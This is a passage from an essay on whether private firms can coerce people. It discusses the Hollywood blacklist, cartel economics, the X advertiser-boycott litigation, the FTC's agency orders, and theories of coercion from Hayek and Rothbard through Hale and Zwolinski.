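Friedman's claim that the market defeated the blacklist is truest of writers. An essay in The Nation describes blacklisted screenwriters moving to cheap houses and getting their scripts to producers through secret channels. Actors couldn't work in secret because their faces were on the screen. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a script is worth $50,000 to a studio and a blacklisted writer will accept $10,000 for it. The studio gains $40,000 by breaking the blacklist, so it will hold back only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure is greater than that. If the writer uses a pseudonym and the chance is one in ten, exposure would have to cost more than $400,000 to deter the studio. If the studio would gain the same $40,000 by hiring a blacklisted actor, any cost above $40,000 would deter it, because exposure is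 certain.

So the market helped where a buyer could hide whom he was dealing with, much as it helps the Communist wheat farmer in Friedman's example. This protection is real, but the dissident has to stay anonymous, and he still sells at a discount, because open bidding between studios might have brought the writer up to $50,000.

Blacklisted people who tried to work openly did much worse. A group of them made *Salt of the Earth* (1954), about a miners' strike. Some laboratories refused to process the film, a projectionists' union refused to show it, and about a dozen cinemas in the country ran it. Trumbo's name returned to the screen in 1960, with *Exodus* and *Spartacus*, thirteen years after the pledge. Bunk holds that the blacklist also narrowed the range of films that studios would make. Ghostwriting did not widen that range, since a studio that bought Trumbo's work in secret still wanted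 a safe story.

Congress's involvement makes the blacklist harder to interpret. The studios made their pledge just after the contempt vote, although no law forbade anyone to hire Trumbo and Salon (2000) stresses that the producers created the blacklist voluntarily. Schwartz documents that blacklisters took their names largely from official sources, including the Attorney General's lists and the committee's hearings. According to MTSU, blacklists were most prominent in the industries that the committee investigated. In the invented example, Congress supplied the list and also made exposure riskier, since a studio caught hiring a Communist could expect a subpoena. The blacklist is therefore weak evidence that firms can keep up a boycott unaided, and because it interrupted careers for so long, it is also weak evidence that the market defeats boycotts quickly.

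### How long cartels last and what they cost

Friedman thought private cartels were generally short-lived unless they could call on government for help. Each member is tempted to sell more by charging slightly less than the others, and high prices attract outside competitors.

Economists express the first of these problems in a simple formula. Suppose *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit every month, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 1/*n* of the profit each month for good, which is worth 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) of a month's profit in total. A firm that undercuts the rest takes one whole month's profit and then nothing, because the others retaliate by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping the agreement pays if

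δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Collusion is easier with fewer firms, since two firms need a δ of only 0.5 but ten need 0.9. It is also easier when members catch cheats quickly, because a cheat then earns extra profit for less time.

Private cartels can last longer than Friedman expected. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed studies of cartels across many industries and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted a decade or more. Cheating ended some of them, but new entrants and the difficulty of revising the agreement when conditions changed were bigger problems. Levenstein and Suslow later studied 81 international cartels that antitrust authorities had caught, none of which had state support, and found an average of about eight years. The vitamin cartel of the 1990s, led by Hoffmann-La Roche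 and BASF, ran in secret for most of a decade, although its vitamin C arm broke down earlier when Chinese producers entered the market.

Such samples omit cartels that failed before anyone noticed and cartels that nobody has caught. Bryant and Eckard (1991) studied 184 American price-fixing cases and estimated that even a cartel that would eventually be caught had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of being caught in any given year.

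The 2014 edition of John Connor's *Price-Fixing Overcharges* collects 2,041 estimates of how much cartels raise prices, drawn from more than 700 studies and court decisions. The median overcharge was 23 per cent, and a few very large ones raised the mean to at least 49 per cent. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015) reanalysed Connor's data, correcting for bias in the original estimates and excluding those above 50 per cent. They arrived at about 16 per cent, which is still a substantial overcharge.

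An overcharge is still a modest threat to freedom. On a $20 book, 23 per cent is $4.60, and few overcharges would count as coercion by Hayek's test. A collective refusal is more serious because the buyer can't get the book at all. The statistics are mostly about prices, because a refusal leaves no overcharge to measure. In theory, a refusal should be less stable than a price cartel, since the members of a price cartel share a profit, while firms that refuse a good customer or a good writer only lose money. But Hollywood's refusal lasted more than twice as long as the average cartel in the 2006 review, which suggests that outside pressure mattered a great deal.

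### Whether the law should forbid them

Rothbard would have left cartels alone. In *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) he compares a cartel to an ordinary company, whose owners also pool their property and agree to act together. If ten people may form a company, he sees no reason why ten companies may not form a cartel. The same comparison raised a problem for the exception above, but Rothbard uses it to defend cartels, though others might use it against merged firms. He adds that a free market soon breaks up any cartel that does not serve consumers, because efficient members resent their quotas and outside firms enter the market. Cartels that last usually have state support. Rothbard had many examples, including the National Recovery Administration, under which the Roosevelt government approved more than 500 codes of "fair competition" that limited competition between firms.

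The claim about stability is weaker than the claim about legitimacy, given those 81 international cartels. The legitimacy claim doesn't depend on stability, since Rothbard counts only violence and the threat of it as coercion. But that defence abandons the argument from alternatives, because it counts a customer as free even when she cannot go elsewhere.

Adam Smith is usually cited on the other side, but his remedy is closer to Rothbard's than his reputation suggests. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he wrote that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public", and that employers were always quietly combining to keep wages down. People less often quote his doubt that any law against such meetings could be enforced or would be "consistent with liberty and justice". He asked only that the law do nothing to encourage them. In a free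 trade, he said, a combination needs every trader's consent and lasts only as long as they all agree.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein makes the classical liberal case for banning cartels. He argues that contracts deserve protection because they normally benefit both parties and also help outsiders by creating more wealth for them to trade with. A cartel contract, however, takes more from outsiders than its members gain. English and American judges used to refuse to enforce such contracts, and Epstein regards a ban as a reasonable next step because it is a simple rule that destroys little of value. He is much more suspicious of rules against single dominant firms, which may have grown large by doing things well. But he accepts that a single firm with a true monopoly, such as a railway with no competitor, should have the old common-law duty to serve everyone on reasonable terms.

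The ordoliberals, a group of German economists and lawyers who wanted a strong state to set the rules of a competitive market, had seen courts help firms use their freedom of contract to abolish competition. In 1897 Germany's highest court upheld a cartel of Saxon wood-pulp makers, and German judges went on enforcing cartel agreements against members who tried to leave. Franz Böhm, who worked on cartels at the economics ministry in the 1920s, later called competition the most brilliant instrument in history for stripping people of power. Walter Eucken concluded that the law should not let anyone use freedom of contract to destroy that freedom.

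Böhm and Eucken best explain why the cartel exception belongs in a theory of freedom and not just in a theory of prices. They valued competition mainly because it kept private people from ruling each other, and saw cheap goods as a further benefit. Their concern extended to single firms. Eucken thought that where a monopoly was unavoidable, a public office should make it behave as though it had competitors. If the purpose of competition is to disperse power, a monopoly is as much of a problem as a cartel.

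### Cartels as private governments

Lawyers still disagree about whether American antitrust law has any purpose of this kind. In *The Antitrust Constitution* (2013), Thomas Nachbar argues that the law not only prevents harm to prices and output but also stops private parties from regulating other people, a task that belongs to bodies answerable to the public.

A 1941 Supreme Court case fits this theory well. The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and textile makers, wanted to stop the copying of its members' designs, which the law did not protect. Its members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers agreed to its terms. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books, fined those who broke the rules, and ran its own courts with a right of appeal, all without voters having any say. The Court called it an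 "extra-governmental agency" and ruled against it without needing to decide whether it had raised dress prices.

In his reply, *Antitrust, Regulatory Harm, and Economic Liberty* (2014), Alan Meese defends the freedom to make contracts that restrict what the parties do afterwards, such as a manufacturer's rule about how dealers may sell its goods. Dealers accept these rules because they expect to gain from them, and Meese denies that such a bargain amounts to regulation in any troubling sense. He argues that a court that struck it down to protect liberty, without evidence of economic harm, would reduce liberty.

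Meese has a good point about the dealer who can sell another maker's goods, but it works less well for the dress shops. According to the Court, more than half of them signed under the threat that Guild members would otherwise not supply them. In 1936 those members sold over 60 per cent of the more expensive dresses, wholesaling at $10.75 and up. Whether a private rule is a bargain or a regulation seems to depend on what else the person who accepts it could have done, which is the argument from alternatives again. Nachbar's theory is most useful as a reminder that a collective refusal usually has a rule behind it and somebody the rule is supposed to discipline.

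### The advertisers and X

Both theories bear on a dispute that began after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. The World Federation of Advertisers had set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to write common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. X sued in 2024, alleging that the members had used GARM to organise a boycott over X's content moderation. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, X's complaint alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising within about two months of Musk's purchase and that dozens more cut back. The federation closed GARM days after the suit. The federation has always said the standards were voluntary, and the companies say each decided for itself where to advertise.

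This case belongs in the third row of the table if the companies decided separately, and in the second if they agreed. No court has settled which, because Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026, ruling that X would lose even if it proved a boycott. She found that X had not alleged a plan to help a rival platform corner the market, or any attempt to stop others from advertising on X. The advertisers had only declined to buy for their own needs. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her remark that X's only asserted harm was that its customers "collectively chose X's competitors over X".

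Boyle's ruling treats antitrust as protecting competition between platforms, and it is hard to fault on those terms. X's complaint looks stronger under Nachbar's theory, where the question is whether the advertisers had tried to regulate what X allowed its users to post. It also matters that X had alternatives. It could sell space to anyone outside the alleged boycott, and many companies belong to no federation, so it was far better off than a screenwriter whom every studio had agreed not to hire.

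The judge's word "customers" raises another difficulty for the exception. Customers who agree to boycott a business are also collectively refusing to deal, and few liberals want to ban that. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to win civil-rights demands. Eight years later it declined to protect a group of Washington lawyers who stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised the lawyers' fees. The advertisers fall somewhere between the two, because they are large companies but X did not accuse them of wanting a higher price.

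X and the federation settled in July 2026, and Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports that the federation promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar. X continued its case against ten advertisers in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas. The Justice Department sided with X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Most recently, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others told the court in a filing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

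The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, got further by reviewing a merger. Omnicom, the third-largest buyer of advertising space on behalf of advertisers, wanted to acquire the fourth-largest, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion, which would cut the number of big agencies from six to five. In the formula above, that lowers the δ needed for collusion only slightly, from about 0.83 to 0.80, but the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also alleged a history of coordination in the industry. It gave the standard reason agencies would want to act together in refusing to place clients' ads on a website. An agency that refuses alone loses that audience to its rivals, whereas agencies that all refuse lose nothing to each other. American Action Forum's *The FTC's DEI for Conservatives* likewise notes that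 competition limits a single firm's refusal but not a coordinated one.

The FTC approved the merger in September 2025 on condition that Omnicom stop directing advertising according to publishers' political views unless a client asks it to. In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over a shared "brand safety floor" that, it alleged, cut off websites accused of misinformation. The three companies settled, Havas followed, and a court approved the orders. FTC restrictions now cover all of the original six, which all settled before any court had ruled on whether they had colluded.

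The exception for cartels supports this ban on agreements between agencies, which still lets advertisers avoid any website they like. But the Omnicom order goes further by forbidding the company, "unilaterally or in concert", to turn away an advertiser because of the advertiser's politics. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that Omnicom could still choose with whom it does business, which is hard to reconcile with that clause. The final version seems broader still, since MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* reports that it covers views about whether news reporting is true. Public Knowledge (2025), a digital-rights group, told the FTC that the proposed order violated the First Amendment.

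A rule about a firm's own refusals belongs in the bottom half of the table, where the case for interfering depends on the firm's customers having nowhere else to go. An advertiser whom Omnicom rejects can try four other large agencies. Omnicom could drop the merger or spend years in court, but it could not choose another regulator in place of the FTC.

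## Rival views of coercion: only force counts, or property counts too

The argument from alternatives treats Omnicom's power over an advertiser differently from the FTC's power over Omnicom, because only the advertiser can go elsewhere. Murray Rothbard would have drawn the same distinction however many agencies the advertiser could choose from, because he thought that refusing to deal with someone never coerces them. The number of agencies would not have mattered to the Columbia law professor Robert Hale either, but he would have found coercion in both cases. He argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that the law coerces people whenever it protects an owner's right to refuse.

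The dispute matters even to people who defend markets only because they make us richer. Economists say that an exchange leaves both sides better off, but Liam Murphy notes in Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007) that this is plausible only if the exchange is free. A shopkeeper who hands over the till at gunpoint also gives up one thing to keep another, but does not do so freely.

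### A fair price for water

Hayek's clearest case of private coercion is the owner of a desert spring who can demand what he likes from settlers who came expecting water at a reasonable price. In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (1981, reprinting a 1961 review), Hamowy asks what price would be reasonable. If Hayek means the competitive price, no market can reveal it, because the owner has no competitors. Hamowy also asks whether the sale becomes coercive at one dollar a gallon, ten, or a thousand, and what follows if the owner wants the settlers' friendship instead of their money.

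The objection is weaker for prices than it looks. Suppose that two springs sold water at 10 cents a gallon until one dried up. The settlers came expecting that price, so we can call $10 extortionate and 11 cents fair without knowing exactly where one turns into the other. Governments have also long set prices for water monopolies, usually by adding a normal profit to the cost of supply. Friendship has no such benchmark, and neither do most of the conditions that an online service sets for its users, such as what they may say there.

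Hamowy then imagines an owner who believes his spring is sacred and will not sell the water at any price. This owner doesn't make the settlers do anything, so he doesn't coerce them by Hayek's definition, yet they are worse off than an extortionist's customers, who at least get to drink. Hamowy counts this against the definition. Hayek could reply that coercion isn't the worst thing one person can do to another. A murderer harms his victim more than a robber does, but only the robber makes the victim serve his purposes. I think the reply works, but it means that someone who objects only to coercion has no complaint against the spring's owner. Similarly, a company that permanently expels a user without warning takes more from her, but controls her less, than one that threatens to expel her unless she deletes a post.

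Hamowy also questions Hayek's remark that someone can coerce a person through what she most values. Hayek was certain that a hostess does not coerce her guests by requiring formal dress. Hamowy supposes that a guest cares above all about his social standing, which will suffer if he misses the party. His tuxedo is at the cleaner's, and he can't get a new one in time. The dress code now threatens what he most values, so Hayek seems committed to calling it coercion. The argument that a platform can coerce a musician whose whole audience follows her there relies on the same phrase. If we read it broadly enough to protect her, we also have to take the guest's complaint seriously, unless we can explain why an audience matters more than social standing.

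### Rothbard on the right to refuse

Rothbard thought that these puzzles arose because Hayek counted some things other than violence as coercion. In the chapter that the Mises Institute reprints, he describes economic power as "the right under freedom to refuse to make an exchange". On this view, an employer who sacks a worker is refusing to go on buying her labour, and everyone has the same right to refuse an exchange.

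Rothbard defends the view that only force counts as coercion with a dilemma. Suppose A refuses to trade with B, and B pulls out a gun and orders him to. If A's refusal was coercion, B is defending himself and we should let him carry on. If it wasn't, B is the aggressor and we should stop him. Rothbard says there is no middle ground. Similarly, he argues that anyone who says the only doctor in a town coerces his neighbours by refusing to treat them during an epidemic implies that they may force him to work, which Rothbard considers slavery.

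The dilemma assumes that we may use force against anything we call coercion. People don't usually reason that way about other wrongs. Someone can think a friend wronged her by breaking a promise without thinking she may hold him at gunpoint until he keeps it. So we could say that the owner of the spring coerces the settlers, that a legal limit on his prices is justified, and that seizing the spring with rifles is not. Rothbard would answer that the police also enforce the price limit with guns, and that their official status makes no difference. He is right that the limit depends on force, but we would still have to ask whether a small use of force to prevent a great hardship can be justified, and his definition can't settle that.

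Rothbard applies the same test to the state. He imagines a society with perfectly general and predictable laws, under which everyone is enslaved every third year and anyone who criticises the government is put to death. He compares it with a society that is completely free except that the monarch commits one arbitrary act of violence against one person each year. The first society satisfies Hayek's demand for general rules, but Rothbard thinks it is obviously less free. In a country of 10 million, each of the monarch's subjects has a one in 10 million chance of being his victim in a given year.

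Rothbard also repeats an example of Hamowy's that counts against judging coercion only by whether the victim has alternatives. Mr X threatens to kill me if I buy anything from Mr Y, but I can get the same goods elsewhere, probably from Mr X. Mr X is clearly coercing me, although Hayek had said that a known threat isn't coercive if I can avoid it, and I can easily avoid this one. Being able to shop elsewhere reduces what I lose by obeying Mr X, but it doesn't make his threat acceptable.

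Strangely, Rothbard himself appeals to alternatives when he defends the manager of a mining town by saying the miners are "free to leave whenever they like". A government with open borders could say the same about its taxpayers, but Rothbard wouldn't accept this defense from a government, because he thinks the state takes taxes by aggressive violence and has no just title to the power it claims. So on his view the manager is innocent because he owns the mine, and he would be innocent even if the miners had nowhere to go.

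On this view, a platform with a monopoly coerces no one when it expels a user for her opinions, even if everybody in the world uses it, because it has only stopped dealing with her. A government that orders the platform to take her back does coerce the owner. These conclusions do not depend on how many rivals the platform has or how easily people can leave the country. The view's main attraction is that a court can apply it without judging how much anyone needs a service.

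### Nozick's couples and the only water hole

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when a choice is voluntary. He says that a choice limited by nature is still voluntary, so a woman who walks because she can't fly walks voluntarily. If other people limit the choice, whether it is voluntary depends on whether they had a right to do what they did.

Nozick illustrates this with 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry. The men all rank the women in the same order, from A to Z, and the women all rank the men from A′ to Z′. A marries A′, B settles for B′, and so on down to Z and Z′, who can marry each other or stay single. Z and Z′ would each have preferred any of the other 25, but those 25 had every right to marry someone else, so Nozick concludes that Z and Z′ marry voluntarily. He argues that a worker who has to choose between working and starving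 also chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

Nozick did, however, limit what owners may do. He adapted a condition from Locke, who held that people may claim unowned things if they leave "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, a claim fails if it leaves others worse off because they can no longer use the thing. So nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nor may an owner do so if he held one of several water holes and all the others dried up through no fault of his. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. This limit applies to owners who act alone as well as those who act together, whereas the exception for cartels usually applies only to those who act together.

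Nozick thus agrees with Hayek about the spring, but for a different reason. The owner has no right to charge what he likes, so settlers who pay an extortionate price don't pay it voluntarily. In a footnote citing the exchange between Hayek and Hamowy, Nozick adds that the situation would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because he had taken special precautions.

The qualification separates people who control a scarce thing from people who created it. Nozick discusses a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Patients may die, but they are no worse off than if he had never existed, and other people can still buy the same chemicals. A platform looks more like the drug than the water hole, since its owner built it with computers and code that others can also get. A critic might say that the scarce thing is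 the other users, and that people who won't join are worse off because their friends have stopped using the telephone. Nozick would probably not have been persuaded, because he measured loss against a world without private ownership of such things, and that world is so poor that he expected only a catastrophe to breach the limit.

Nozick also denied that dependence gives people a claim. In his example, you lend your bus to some neighbours for a year and they organise their lives around it, but they have no right to a say in what you do with it when you come home. This goes against Hayek's suggestion that people may be entitled to a service they have come to rely on. But Nozick's neighbours knew when the owner would be back, whereas someone who builds a business on a platform may know only that the owner can change the rules at any time. A libertarian would say that she accepted this risk,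 though she might reply that nobody offered her better terms.

### What the rights-based definition assumes

On Nozick's account, we have to know who has a right to what before we can say whether anyone is forced to do anything. G. A. Cohen thought this made the libertarian case for property circular. Libertarians say that private property is just because it leaves people free. But if I am unfree only when someone violates my rights, then a landowner who keeps me off his field makes me unfree only if he has no right to the field, and that right is what libertarians were trying to justify.

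Cohen added that the definition distorts what we ordinarily mean. It implies that a murderer rightly imprisoned by a court is not unfree. Cohen also describes two villagers who each cross a farmer's land every day. Victor has a legal right of way over Fred's land, while William crosses Giles's land only because Giles doesn't mind. When both farmers put up fences, both villagers have to walk the long way round. On the rights-based definition, Fred forces Victor to take another route, but Giles doesn't force William to. Giles may have done nothing wrong, but he has blocked William's path just as Fred has blocked Victor's.

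In Cohen's view, Giles interferes with William just as a shopkeeper interferes with someone who tries to carry off a jacket she can't pay for. Cohen calls a system of property "a distribution of rights of interference" (quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, 2006). In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, a draft reply to Cohen, Freiman illustrates the same point with a man who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket and is forced out.

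Gordon defends the libertarians in *Analytical Marxism versus Libertarian Rights*. He says that Cohen's objection depends on challenging the justice of capitalist property, and that libertarians need not simply assume that nobody owned the world in common at the start. This answers the charge of circularity if libertarians have a separate argument that the first owners acquired their property justly. But their case then rests entirely on that argument. Saying that exchanges are voluntary adds nothing to it, and libertarians can no longer offer freedom as an independent reason for preferring firms to states.

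Another problem for Nozick is how people actually acquired their property. By his test, a worker chooses freely if everyone before her acted within their rights, but he accepts that people have stolen, defrauded and enslaved one another to get what they own. He calls for a principle to correct these wrongs but doesn't work one out. So in any real country, we can't use his account to determine whether a given worker's choice is voluntary, because nobody knows how far the ownership of the land and factories around her rests on old injustices. The same problem applies to platforms, to the extent that their founders' capital came from earlier property.

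Some economists in Rothbard's own Austrian school also have doubts. Megger and Wysocki criticise colleagues who build a libertarian theory of property into their definition of coercion.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti objects to a different part of Nozick's view. In a 1998 article she argues that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whoever or whatever took the others away. In one of her examples, Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She may leave, but she would die on the way, so she stays although she longs to go. In the other, Wendy lives in a city surrounded by electric wire that she couldn't cross, but she has everything she wants there and has never wished to leave. Olsaretti says that Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy doesn't, although only Daisy is free to leave.

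This explains why Nozick's example of the couples is a poor analogy for his worker's choice. Z can refuse Z′ and lead a good life alone, but the worker who refuses the only job will starve. It also complicates the argument from alternatives, which treats the freedom to leave as what matters. Daisy has that freedom but can't use it. Wendy can't leave her city and doesn't mind, but if the wire-builders later made it unbearable, she would be trapped.

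Olsaretti also separates the choice of whether to play a game from the choices people make within it. A worker who can pick among fifty employers may still have no choice about whether to work for anyone. This is a good objection to Friedman, who argues that a churchgoing employer can't easily dictate his staff's religion because they can find another job. Their ability to change jobs doesn't show that they could live without an employer.

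Calling a choice involuntary doesn't tell us who is to blame for it, and in Daisy's case a desert limits her options. The economist Michael Munger agrees that circumstances can be coercive and that this shows up as unequal bargaining power. He calls a truly voluntary exchange "euvoluntary," but the article in which he developed the idea, *Euvoluntary or Not, Exchange Is Just*, also defends exchanges that don't meet that standard. Forbidding a desperate person's best bargain usually leaves her with something worse. So one can accept Olsaretti's point and still oppose regulating the employer.

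In 1983, Cohen raised another difficulty by imagining ten people in a locked room with one key. The door will let out only one person before closing for good. Nobody is competing for the key, so each person is free to take it and leave, but they can't all leave. Cohen thought workers were in a similar position, because any one of them might open a shop but most of them could not. If he is right, the fact that each person has an alternative doesn't show that they could all take it. By contrast, a platform user loses much less by leaving with all her friends than by leaving alone.

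### Hale and the hungry worker

Hale was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep the peace, enforce contracts and otherwise mostly leave people alone. Carver thought that when a government protects property, it only stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that the law also stops people who use no force, such as someone who walks quietly across an empty field. So when the state enforces property, it goes beyond keeping the peace and makes non-owners keep away from things unless the owner agrees.

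The owner can then set a price for letting others use the property. Hale gives the example of a five-cent bag of peanuts. The law forbids me to eat the peanuts without the owner's consent, and I pay the owner to lift the ban. Hale also applies the argument to a man with no money.

1. The man must eat, and somebody owns all the food around him. The law forbids him to take it.
2. He could grow his own, but somebody owns the land, and the law forbids him to plant it.
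3. He could make something to sell, but he would need equipment, and somebody owns that too.
4. The owners will lift these bans for money, and he can get money only by working for one of them.
5. So, in Hale's words, "It is the law that coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation".

Each owner separately declines to give food away, and the man goes hungry just as he would if they had agreed to refuse him.

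Hale thought that the harder it is for a worker to find another job, the more effective an employer's threat to withhold wages becomes. Suppose that a second employer pays $20 a day and the walk to his factory costs the worker $1 a day. The first employer can then offer as little as $19. If there is no second employer, the first can cut the wage until it only just keeps the worker fit for work. Hale says that the employer would feed his horses on the same principle. Friedman would agree with the arithmetic, but Hale holds that the worker who earns $19 is still working under a legal threat, because the same law backs every other employer he could turn to.

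Hale thought that workers and customers, as well as owners, coerce others. Workers threaten to withdraw their labour, customers threaten to keep their money, and employers pay high wages to escape the workers' threat. He concluded that nearly all incomes come from coercion of some kind. In a later article, *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, he argued that freedom of contract also involves more coercion than people realised.

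Hale deliberately chose this broad meaning and used the word without moral judgment, insisting that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it". He rejected defining coercion as a threat to break a legal duty, because private coercion would then be illegal by definition, and it would be pointless to ask whether a legal system allows it. He also rejected defining it as a threat to break a moral duty, because we would then have to condemn an act before we could call it coercive, so we couldn't condemn it for being coercive. Cohen later made a similar objection to libertarians.

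His most radical conclusion was that taking control of a factory from its owner and giving it to officials or a union would not change how much constraint people exercise with the government's help, only which people exercise it. By this reasoning, the bookshop's refusal to stock the pamphlet depends on the police just as the government's ban does, because they would remove a writer who insisted on filling the shelves with his own copies. A law requiring the shop to stock the pamphlet would shift the power to decide from the owner to the writer.

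Hale would still say that a platform's power comes partly from the state, even though a platform can close an account by changing a record on its own computers and so may seem to need the police less than a shop does. The law stops the expelled user from breaking into those computers, and may stop rivals from copying what is on them. If Hale is right, it is a mistake to compare the power of states with the power of firms as though they were separate, as the argument from alternatives does.

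### Hale's new admirers

According to the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, Hale now has followers on both the left and the right. Zwolinski's paper *Are markets coercive?* (2026) replies to them and to the libertarians. The followers on the left are the legal scholars of the Law and Political Economy movement, who study how law creates markets and distributes power within them. In their 2020 manifesto, Jedediah Britton-Purdy and his co-authors describe economic life as a system of mutual coercion in which each person's power depends on what the law entitles her to.

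On the right, the journalist Sohrab Ahmari drew on Hale's 1923 essay to argue in 2023 that private employers can be tyrants. One of his examples is contract clauses that make workers take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who wants government to pursue a traditional idea of the common good, cites Hale for the claim that "power is always conserved". If so, nobody can object that a regulation brings power into a free market, because power was already there.

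Zwolinski distinguishes two ways of using Hale. Ahmari mostly uses him to criticise markets, arguing that they are coercive and coercion is bad. Vermeule uses him to defend regulation, arguing that markets coerce people too, so avoiding coercion is no reason to prefer them to regulation. Vermeule's argument depends on coercion being everywhere, but then coercion can't be a special complaint against employers. Ahmari himself grants that coercion is inevitable in human affairs.

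This is a fair criticism of anyone who makes both arguments, but it may be less damaging to the left-wing scholars. They could say that coercion always needs a justification and that some forms have one, and so consistently find coercion in every economy but condemn it only in some. But they would need a way to tell which forms are justified, and Hale's idea of coercion doesn't provide one.

### Kidneys and factories

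Zwolinski's main objection is that Hale's reasoning about property would also make people's rights over their own bodies coercive. Hale counts property as coercive because it is a right to exclude others, the state enforces it, and it narrows what others can do. A person's right over her own body has the same features. The law forbids others to take her kidney and punishes them if they try, and someone who will die without a transplant has fewer options because she may refuse. On Hale's account, then, she coerces the patient by keeping her kidney, and a woman who refuses to have sex coerces the man who wants her to. Zwolinski thinks these results show that Hale's account is mistaken.

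Hale's defenders can point to a remark in his 1923 essay that the law neither creates nor destroys the worker's power to withhold his labour. They could argue that only powers the law creates are coercive, and that the power to refuse work is natural. Zwolinski replies that Hale calls the worker's refusal coercion in the same passage, that the law protects bodies at least as firmly as factories, and that excluding natural powers brings in the kind of moral judgment Hale wanted to leave out.

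Hale could also accept the result. He said that calling something coercive doesn't condemn it, so he could agree that the woman coerces the patient and add that she is entirely right to. Zwolinski answers that this makes the word useless. If moving rights around never changes the total amount of coercion, there is as much of it in Sweden as in North Korea, and we can't use it to compare them. American courts were striking down economic reforms in the name of freedom, and Barbara Fried, who wrote a sympathetic study of Hale, thought his argument was probably largely a tactic to deprive them of that justification.

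Zwolinski is right about Hale's use of the word "coercion" but a little unfair to Hale, who had another way to compare societies. Hale separates coercion from the physical power to do what one wants. Traffic police coerce drivers, but they also make it easier for everyone to get across town. Hale says that Carver's system might be more or less free than communism in this second sense, depending on what it was like to work in a communist factory. So he could prefer Sweden to North Korea because people in Sweden can do more of what they want, but he could not say that they face less coercion.

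### Weighing coercion

Zwolinski's own proposal is to treat the question of whether something is coercion separately from the question of how much it matters. He defines coercion, without any moral test, as the restriction of people's options by human agents who use power that an institution backs. A landslide that blocks a road doesn't coerce anyone, but a zoning law that blocks it does. So does a homeowner who keeps strangers off her lawn, though only trivially. To judge how serious a case is, he looks at three things:

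- the importance of the options that people lose, such as the chance to earn a living or practise a religion
- the availability of alternatives
- the directness of the compulsion, from physical control over someone's body down to the remote effects of property law

He tests this on a company town where one employer offers subsistence wages and dangerous work, and anyone who refuses faces destitution. The coercion is serious on all three counts because the workers' survival is at stake, they have nowhere else to go, and the employer can sack them at will and govern much of their daily lives. He then describes a labour market where many employers pay well above subsistence and the state provides unemployment insurance. Workers there still have to earn a living, as Olsaretti would point out, but the insurance makes that less harsh, and they can leave any particular boss. The coercion is real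 but much less worrying, because workers who refuse a job face only a moderate loss, have other options, and are less subject to any one employer's power.

Mandatory arbitration, which troubled Ahmari, falls somewhere between these. If only a few employers require it, a worker who wants to keep her right to go to court can work for someone else. If nearly all do, she can't, even if each one adopted the clause separately. Parallel conduct this widespread is therefore as serious for her as a cartel would be.

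This restores a good part of the argument from alternatives. It explains why a monopoly is worse for freedom than a competitive market, which Rothbard can't do, because neither involves coercion in his sense. It also weakens most of Hamowy's objection about the price of water, because a higher price just makes the coercion worse, so we no longer need to find the price at which coercion begins. But alternatives are now one consideration among three, and the account doesn't single out the state, which is special only if its coercion is worse than a firm's. Zwolinski applies the same test to laws. He thinks a safety rule restricts an employer who has many other options in order to protect workers who have few, while a licensing rule that keeps poor people out of a trade takes away something central to their lives.

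He doesn't say how to combine the scores, and the method affects the cases that matter most here. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1, where higher is worse.

| Case | Importance | Lack of alternatives | Directness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state with open borders bans a religion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| A platform closes a musician's account | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.128 |
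| Mr X threatens to kill me if I shop at Mr Y's | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| A homeowner keeps strangers off her lawn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.001 |

If we add the scores, the state does worse than the platform, but if we multiply them, the platform does worse, because easy exit then cancels most of what is wrong with the ban. Multiplying gives the argument from alternatives its strongest form, but it also gives Mr X's death threat 0.01 out of a possible 1, which can't be right. Adding gives it 1.2 out of a possible 3, which seems more sensible. So Hamowy's example against Hayek is also a reason to think that force matters even when people can easily avoid it.

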